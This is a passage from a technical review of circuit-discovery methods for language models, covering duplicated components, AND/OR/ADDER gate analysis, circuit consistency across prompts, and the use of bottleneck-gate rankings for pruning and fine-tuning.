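When two components are duplicates, two half-open gates deliver as much signal as one open gate, with half the noise and a far smaller penalty. For any fixed total of the two gate weights, an equal split minimizes both the noise and the penalty, so the noise objective keeps both copies. Summing the penalties over gates discourages duplicates only when closing a gate leaves the output unchanged, and here closing one changes the output.

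A gate weight can reflect both the information a component carries and the harm that adding noise to it would do. For two heads that are copies of each other, the effect would be weaker if later layers could read them separately and filter out the noisy one. Real heads are also rarely exact copies.

When more components carry copies of the same signal s, each one needs a lower weight. To reach a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, a single component needs a weight of 0.5, two copies need 0.41 each, and ten copies need 0.24 each. Keeping only the k components with the highest weights could therefore drop all ten copies while keeping less important components.

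The result of the leave-one-out test on the pair depends on the replacement. If one copy is replaced with its average, the behaviour survives, so either copy can be removed. Replacing one with noise leaves s plus unit noise, so both look necessary. Replacing one with its activation from a contrast prompt whose signal is −s makes the sum zero, and the behaviour disappears. Researchers who claim that no component is removable need to state which replacement they used, just as they do when they claim sufficiency.

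### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) treat duplication as one of three ways components can combine, which they call AND, OR and ADDER gates. Here "gate" means a logical relation, not a noise level. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and in an ADDER gate each input contributes separately.

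They built a one-layer toy model with two heads and changed the function that reads the heads' sum. Its outputs were as follows.

| | Both heads on | Only head A on | Only head B on | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

*Noising* starts from the ordinary run and switches components off. Switching off one head changes the AND and ADDER outputs but not the OR output. *Denoising* starts with every component switched off, or from a run on a contrast prompt, and restores components from the ordinary run. Restoring one head changes the OR and ADDER outputs but not the AND output.

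Under noising, ACDC and edge pruning found one of the two heads in the OR gate and attribution patching found neither, as expected from how these methods treat duplicated heads. The choice of head depended on the search order in ACDC and on the starting mask values in edge pruning. Under denoising, all three methods recovered the whole OR gate but missed heads in the AND gate in the same way.

The smallest subnetwork that fully matches the model contains every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate. A subnetwork whose removal breaks the behaviour, which Chen and colleagues call complete, needs every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND gate. A minimal sufficient subnetwork therefore omits the backup edges in OR gates, so removing it from the model may not break the behaviour.

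Chen and colleagues recover all three kinds by running both noising and denoising and comparing the edges in the two resulting circuits. They label edges found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER. The two circuits need about the same number of edges, or they will mislabel some ADDER edges.

The experiments tested GPT-2 small on indirect-object, greater-than and grammatical-agreement tasks, using circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Combined circuits matched the model about as well as noising circuits of the same size, and removing them did more damage than removing the noising circuits. On the indirect-object task, removing one OR edge had little effect. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one.

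The combined circuits also varied less between runs. Across 30 random seeds on the indirect-object task, two combined circuits differed in fewer edges, on average, than two noising circuits did. The table gives the size of this gap.

| Edges in the circuit | ACDC | Attribution patching | Edge pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

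The large figures for edge pruning fit the idea that mask training picks arbitrarily among backups. But the combined version of edge pruning averages two separately trained masks, and averaging alone would remove some of the variation.

IBCircuit is a noising method because it starts with the ordinary run and disturbs it, so by this analysis it should keep one edge from each OR gate. But the toy model switched heads off with zeros, whereas noise on a backup head can disturb the component that reads from both heads even when the other head is intact. Noise gates may therefore recover more of an OR gate than on-off masks do, but leave removable parts in the subnetwork. A toy model whose two heads' outputs vary from prompt to prompt would be enough to test this.

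Chen and colleagues sorted the edges of the indirect-object circuit and found that inputs to an OR gate almost always came from heads with the same function, while inputs to an AND gate usually came from heads with different functions. In one OR gate, for example, several induction heads feed a head that steers attention away from the repeated name. For understanding the mechanism, a missing OR edge is therefore often a second example of a function the circuit already includes.

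### Consistency across prompts and specificity to a task

Even a subnetwork with no removable component might work only on average across prompts, or be equally useful for every task. Li and Subramani (2026) tested both possibilities in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about colours, and the easy and hard sets of a science exam.

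For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit consisted of the components that were in this top 10% for at least half of the prompts. *Consistency* is the average share of a prompt's top components that belong to the task's circuit. To measure *specificity*, they set a circuit's activations to zero and compared the drop in accuracy on its own task with the average drop from removing the other tasks' circuits.

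| | Heads and MLP layers | Single MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median consistency, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median consistency, relevance patching | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Extra damage to own task, integrated gradients | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Extra damage to own task, relevance patching | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Relevance patching is a variant of attribution patching that replaces the gradient with a signal designed to conserve the total score between layers. With either method, circuits of whole components recurred across prompts but mattered almost as much to other tasks. Neuron circuits were specific to their task, but few neurons recurred across prompts. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros led to the same conclusions.

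In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP layers. IBCircuit's original node version gates only attention heads, so its circuits leave out most of these shared components and could be more specific to each task. CircuitKIT's version includes MLP layers, so its circuits may include the shared ones. Bian and colleagues had circuits for two behaviours in the same model, so they could have removed the greater-than heads and measured indirect-object performance, but they don't report doing this.

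The choice of method also affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. The two attribution methods produced circuits for the same task that shared 23% of their combined components on average, while integrated-gradient circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* shows that one circuit can also hide several mechanisms. It compared addition with *entity binding* in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in each box and then names the contents of one box. Each circuit kept 5% of the edges, and the scores use the F scale from the previous section.

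| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Of the edges in the mixed circuit, 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither. A leave-one-out test on the mixed prompts could classify every edge as necessary, even though many would be unused on any given prompt. IBCircuit could have the same problem because it uses the same gates for all prompts.

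Mixtures also occur within a single task. The same work compared 136 pairs of task variants, differing in wording, complexity or subject, across three models and four tasks. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant, in 86 only one did, and in seven neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for naming the first object in a list scored 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 on prompts asking for the eighth.

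As a remedy, it proposes grouping prompts by their attribution scores and finding a circuit for each group. In the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, the groups largely separated the two variants. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently better separated than circuits from random groups. Separate noise gates for each group would be a natural extension, but another method would still have to produce the groups.

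### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even on a fixed set of prompts, two subnetworks may both work while sharing almost no edges. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* searched for such alternatives by training edge masks on GPT-2, then training again with a penalty on edges from the earlier result. It replaced the values carried by removed edges with zeros, and it calls a subnetwork that still works under this replacement a *sheaf*.

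Two subnetworks for the indirect-object task, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both scored the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges found in at least one of them. Random selections of the same sizes would share about 46 edges. Removing either subnetwork lowered the model's accuracy to about 46%, so each also passed the usual check that the behaviour depends on it.

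The model fails without the first subnetwork, even though 1,193 of the second subnetwork's 1,289 edges remain. The second subnetwork must either need some of the edges it shares with the first or work only when the rest of the model is turned off. In the latter case, mask training may have assembled a route that the intact model does not use. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* instead concludes that several mechanisms coexist in normal operation, and distinguishes this from backup heads that become active only after damage.

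The search also produced a subnetwork with just three edges. When any one of the three was forbidden, a new search still found another good subnetwork. The three-edge subnetwork could still pass a leave-one-out test, because it might stop working if any one of its edges is removed, even though other subnetworks do the task without that edge.

Leaving out components can never show that a subnetwork is the only one that carries a behaviour. It can support the narrower claim that the subnetwork is sufficient and that no single component can be removed without losing sufficiency, given the stated prompts, metric and replacement for omitted components. Repeating the search with a penalty on the components kept the first time would show whether alternatives are easy to find. With noise gates, one could apply this penalty by increasing β for those components.

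### The case for a ranking without a unique circuit

Defenders can reply that a graded ranking can be useful without singling out one subnetwork. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* itself treats a discovered circuit as one valid realisation among many, and Li and Subramani raise the possibility of defining a circuit as a "soft" subgraph that varies with the input.

Sun found that in Gemma-2-2B, additions with a longer first number had clearly different edge rankings from additions with a longer second number. A model that treated addition as commutative should handle both alike, but swapping the lengths changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points in some cases. In phi-1.5, adding brackets to logical expressions that contained only "not" changed the rankings and lowered accuracy by 40%, though the brackets didn't affect the correct answer. Neither comparison required a cutoff or a unique circuit,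 but both show only a correlation, not that the difference in circuits caused the errors.

Sun also defends treating duplicate mechanisms as different. A model that solves one problem in two ways has a longer description, and learning theory gives weaker generalisation guarantees for such models. On that view, a ranking that changes when the model switches between duplicates reveals something about the model.

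This reply is reasonable, but it requires comparable rankings. For the same prompt, the component scores from Li and Subramani's two attribution methods had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Noise gates also distort the rankings, because ten copies of a vital signal can each rank below a less important component that has no copy. Comparing gate rankings between tasks or models is therefore safest when the method, noise and β are the same, and when repeated runs show how much the ranking changes by chance.

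## Applying the method to new data, pruning and fine-tuning

Bian and colleagues present IBCircuit as a method for any task because it doesn't require hand-designed replacement activations. But they tested it only on GPT-2 models and on two behaviours that already had contrast prompts. Being able to work without contrast prompts matters more for ordinary datasets, and most of the evidence on those comes from the CircuitKIT library.

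### Why contrast prompts are hard to build

A contrast prompt has to change the model's answer, change little else and keep the same number of tokens. Swapping one single-token name for another is enough in a fixed template but often fails with free-form questions. Replacing "Paris" with "Lyon" changes the right answer to "Is Paris the capital of France?" but not to "Is Paris in Europe?". A longer name may also take more tokens, which rules the pair out for attribution patching.

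Seth and colleagues built tools that write contrast prompts automatically by swapping a named entity for another of the same type, swapping a word for one with the same part of speech, or reversing who does what to whom. These edits depend on recognisable sentence structure, and the CircuitKIT paper warns that safety-related prompts and prompts for instruction-tuned models may contain nothing the tools can change. It recommends that users supply their own contrast prompts for such data. By default, CircuitKIT drops pairs whose prompts differ in length, which avoids spurious scores but means that the circuit reflects only pairs of equal length.

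*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) also argues that reliance on templates and clean contrasts limits circuit discovery on varied natural text. To address this without noise gates, it adapts CD-T, the decomposition method from CircuitKIT's GPT-2 comparison, by using activations averaged with equal weight for each label.

### Refusal in a Qwen model

Seth and colleagues tried discovery with and without pairs on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used a 334-row file of benign requests, harmful requests and yes-or-no answers for detecting jailbreaks (attempts to make a model comply with harmful requests).

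| | Attribution with integrated gradients | IBCircuit |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast prompts | benign requests | none |
| Records used | 265 | 334 |
| Components kept | 256 of 364 heads and MLP layers | 30,106 of 43,008 neurons |
| Result | recovered 85% of the refusal gap | probability of the correct answer 0.902, against 0.874 for the full model |
| Time (minutes) | 4.5 | 2.7 |

IBCircuit could use every record, while the paired method had to drop 69 because their token counts differed. The run therefore shows that IBCircuit can be run on data without pairs, but it is much weaker evidence that the neurons it kept are where refusal happens.

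One reason is that IBCircuit kept 70% of the neurons. The run also seems to have gated only the attention channels or only the MLP dimensions. If the other kind stayed intact, the subnetwork contained 85% of the two kinds combined. A random selection of that size might also do well, and Seth and colleagues report no random control for this run. They did compare the paired circuit with random subgraphs of equal size, and the circuit's refusal score was 1.71 times as high.

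In *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026), Eswar, Seth and colleagues selected neurons by attribution and intervened on them to make models refuse harmful requests. Choosing the same number of neurons in each layer at random did not produce the effect, so it came from which neurons they chose, not from how many they took from each layer. A suitable control for the Qwen run would likewise keep a random 70% of the gated neurons in each layer.

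The choice of prompts could be a bigger problem. For the paired method, Seth and colleagues used harmful requests as the ordinary prompts, with "No" as the correct answer, and benign requests as the contrast prompts, with "Yes" as the correct answer. The run without pairs left out the contrast prompts. If it used the same ordinary prompts, "No" was the correct answer to all 334 prompts, and a subnetwork that always answered "No" would get a perfect score.

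Noise gates could easily produce such a subnetwork. Calibrated noise preserves each component's average, and here the averages would come entirely from prompts that call for a refusal. The model might keep answering "No" with almost no information about the request. The training prompts don't have to be paired, but they do have to include different answers, as a mixture of harmful and benign requests would. Testing on both kinds of request would show whether the subnetwork can distinguish them.

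The subnetwork also gave the correct answer a higher probability than the full model did, so it performed better but did not match the model more closely. The paper doesn't specify what replaced everything outside the subnetwork in this test, and it reports no test of the IBCircuit neurons with zeros as the replacement. The paired circuit did badly when zeros replaced everything else, with a refusal score on harmful requests below the full model's score on benign ones.

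### Pruning a Llama model

Pruning uses the ranking to remove the components with the lowest scores. Seth and colleagues pruned 30% of the attention heads and MLP layers of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by setting their outputs to zero. They computed the rankings from 128 examples of BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and measured accuracy on other examples.

They also measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 11 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens. The accuracies below are the published retention figures multiplied by the unpruned model's accuracy.

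| Ranking | Share of accuracy kept | BoolQ accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned model | 100% | 0.755 | 11.05 |
| Taylor | 102.7% | 0.775 | 93.6 |
| IBCircuit | 98.6% | 0.744 | 156.2 |
| EAP-GP | 92.7% | 0.700 | 56.0 |
| EAP | 86.6% | 0.654 | 90.0 |
| EAP-IG | 57.1% | 0.431 | 35.5 |
| Random | 51.9% | 0.392 | 340,000 |
| CD-T | 50.2% | 0.379 | 1,407 |
| Magnitude | 50.1% | 0.378 | 3,335 |
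| Wanda | 50.1% | 0.378 | 13,000 |

Magnitude, Wanda and Taylor are standard pruning criteria. Taylor uses gradients to estimate how much the loss would rise if a component were removed.

Pruning with IBCircuit's ranking preserved nearly all of the model's accuracy on BoolQ, but its perplexity rose fourteenfold (an increase in loss of 2.65 nats per token), making it a poor general language model. This is unsurprising, since the gates were fitted to BoolQ prompts and the loss had no term to preserve performance on other text. Pruning with EAP-IG gave the lowest perplexity of any pruned model, but its accuracy on BoolQ was worse than random guessing. Both measures are therefore needed to judge whether a pruned model is usable. The Taylor ranking did better than IBCircuit's on both, so this study gives no reason to prefer the bottleneck ranking for pruning.

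The retention percentages make weak results look better than they are, since random guessing would retain 66% of the accuracy. CD-T, magnitude and Wanda all ended near 0.38, which suggests that those models gave the same answer to almost every question. If so, always giving the other answer would score about 0.62, or 82% retention. EAP's 86.6% is only slightly better than that, while IBCircuit and Taylor are clearly better.

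The random control is also weak evidence about how well a method ranks heads. Removing 30% of components at random would remove about 30% of the MLP layers, each of which has far more weights than a single head. A ranking that put all the MLP layers near the top would avoid most of the resulting damage, even if it ordered the heads at random. The CircuitKIT paper doesn't report how many MLP layers each method removed. A random control that removed the same number of heads and the same number of MLP layers as IBCircuit would test whether IBCircuit does more than keep MLP layers.

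Seth and colleagues also tested whether a good sufficiency score predicts good pruning. Across ten ranking methods, higher scores with contrast activations correlated with lower accuracy after pruning (rank correlation −0.78). This may be partly because pruning sets outputs to zero, whereas contrast activations preserve whatever a prompt and its contrast share. Zeroing outputs may also have favoured IBCircuit, which ranked higher with zeros than with contrast activations in the GPT-2 comparison.

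The correlation comes from one model, one task and one seed, and several of the ten methods are variants of each other. Seth and colleagues took the run from a larger audit of two models and two tasks, *Faithfulness is not actionability*, which they list as under review. They say the findings replicate qualitatively, but the correlation changes sign between tasks. CircuitKIT's developers ran the audit with their own library, so an independent replication would be valuable.

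*Quantisation* stores weights with fewer bits instead of removing components. Seth and colleagues used each ranking to choose which components to keep at higher precision. Across nine ranking methods, the sufficiency score with zeros predicted accuracy after quantisation (a correlation of 0.73, p = 0.031), but the score with contrast activations did not (0.23, p = 0.55). They suggest that replacement with zeros is closer to quantisation error. This is more a reasonable hypothesis than an established result, because they compared only nine methods and tested several correlations.

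Memory is a practical limit when ranking components with IBCircuit for any of these uses. CircuitKIT uses a single training batch, and a BoolQ prompt, which contains a whole passage, takes far more memory than a 14-token indirect-object prompt.

### Noise gates designed for compression

Researchers had used bottleneck noise to shrink networks well before IBCircuit. Dai, Zhu and Wipf (2018), in *Compressing Neural Networks using the Variational Information Bottleneck*, put a gate on every neuron and called the result VIBNet. If f is a neuron's usual output, the gated output is

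h = (μ + σε) f, with ε drawn from N(0, 1)

Here μ and σ are trained numbers for each neuron, not measured statistics as in IBCircuit. With μ = 1 and σ = 0, the network behaves normally. The loss combines the prediction error on the correct labels with a penalty on the information each layer takes from the one before. For one neuron, the penalty is proportional to

log(1 + μ²/σ²)

This has the same form as the exact information a calibrated gate passes, ½ log(1 + λ²/(1 − λ)²), with μ/σ in place of λ/(1 − λ). A VIBNet gate with μ = σ therefore corresponds to a calibrated gate with λ = 0.5.

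The resemblance is only partial, because the noise in VIBNet is proportional to the neuron's own output. Dai and colleagues also dropped a term from their derivation because training worked well without it, so the penalty is no longer a strict upper bound on information. They say one can view the bottleneck as loose inspiration for the loss, which they justify separately by its tendency to produce sparse networks.

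The logarithm causes this sparsity. Two neurons with μ²/σ² = 4 have a total penalty of 2 log 5, or 3.22, while one neuron at 8 and another at 0 have a total of log 9, or 2.20. Training therefore tends to concentrate useful information in a few neurons, and neurons whose ratio reaches zero can be deleted. The network's weights train along with the gates, so the remaining neurons can take over the functions of the deleted ones. This is useful for compression, but the pruned network no longer describes how the original network worked.

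*VTrans* (Dutta, Gupta and Agarwal, 2024) applied these gates to transformers, placing them on the embeddings, the attention heads, the hidden and output units of the MLP layers, and whole layers. After training, the method uses a threshold on log(μ²/σ²) to select what to remove. An extra penalty steers the model to a size the user chooses, and *distillation* trains the pruned model to imitate the original's outputs and internal activations.

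Their fastest version, Faster-VTrans, is the closest to IBCircuit because it freezes most of the original weights.

| | IBCircuit | VIBNet | Faster-VTrans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated output | λh + (1 − λ)ε | (μ + σε)f | (μ + σε)f |
| In place of a closed component | noise with its usual mean and variance | nothing, after deletion | nothing, after deletion |
| Training target | the full model's output | correct labels | correct labels and the original model |
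| Model weights | frozen | trained | frozen, except biases and normalisation |
| Aim | explain a behaviour | shrink the network | shrink the network |

The next table shows how much retraining helps, measured by average scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Fast-VTrans and Faster-VTrans both use about 3% of the data, but Fast-VTrans also trains the remaining weights.

| | GPT-2 small, 125 to 82 million parameters | BERT, 109 to 28 million parameters |
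|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.2 | 84.8 |
| VTrans, all data | 80.7 | 81.0 |
| Fast-VTrans | 80.0 | 77.8 |
| Faster-VTrans | 78.9 | 73.9 |

Freezing the weights lowered the score by 1.1 points for GPT-2 and 3.9 points for the much more heavily pruned BERT. It also cut training from 2.8 hours of GPU time to about 1 for GPT-2, and from 2 hours to about 0.7 for BERT. Dutta and colleagues averaged their results over five random seeds, unlike the single-seed studies in CircuitKIT.

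Dutta and colleagues also used Faster-VTrans to reduce LLaMA-2 from 7 billion to 3 billion parameters, which raised its perplexity on WikiText-2 from 5.11 to 11.8. Perplexity rose far more in the Llama model that Seth and colleagues pruned with IBCircuit, but the results aren't directly comparable, because Seth and colleagues pruned for BoolQ and retrained nothing, while Dutta and colleagues pruned for WikiText-2 itself and retrained the biases and normalisation.

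Using IBCircuit's ranking for pruning also creates a mismatch, because a closed gate in training still passes the component's average output, while the pruned model receives zero. One could instead add each removed component's average back as a constant, which would barely increase the model's size. This might reduce the damage to both accuracy and perplexity, and would be easy to test.

### Fine-tuning only the chosen components

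If a ranking identifies the components that matter for a task, fine-tuning only those might improve performance on the task and disturb the rest of the model less. Seth and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and BoolQ. They trained the top 30% of components on 500 examples and froze the rest, then compared the result with training a random 30% and with training all the weights. Accuracy before fine-tuning was 0.413, measured with a different protocol from the pruning study.

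| Ranking | Chosen 30% | Random 30% | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBCircuit | 0.697 | 0.667 | 0.677 |
| EAP-IG | 0.670 | 0.663 | 0.663 |
| EAP | 0.653 | 0.657 | 0.683 |
| Taylor | 0.690 | 0.663 | 0.663 |

IBCircuit had the largest advantage over a random choice, at 3 percentage points. On a 300-question test, that is nine more correct answers, which is within the range of chance. The last column shows similar variation, with accuracy differing by up to two points between groups of runs even though training all the weights doesn't depend on the ranking. Across 16 combinations of ranking method and model in the larger audit, the average advantage over a random choice was −0.001, which Seth and colleagues call a null result.

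Training the components IBCircuit selected also gave no advantage in perplexity over training a random selection. Perplexity rose from 11.05 in the original model to 12.1 after training IBCircuit's selection, 11.7 after training a random selection and 14.2 after training all the weights. Freezing 70% of the model limited the increase with either selection.

*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* reports a more positive result for circuits found with its version of CD-T. Fine-tuning only the task-relevant heads and the normalisation layers was highly competitive when transferring sentiment classification between languages with little training data. But fine-tuning a random 30% of components also raised BoolQ accuracy from 0.413 to about 0.66, so showing that the choice of heads mattered requires a comparison with the same number of random heads.
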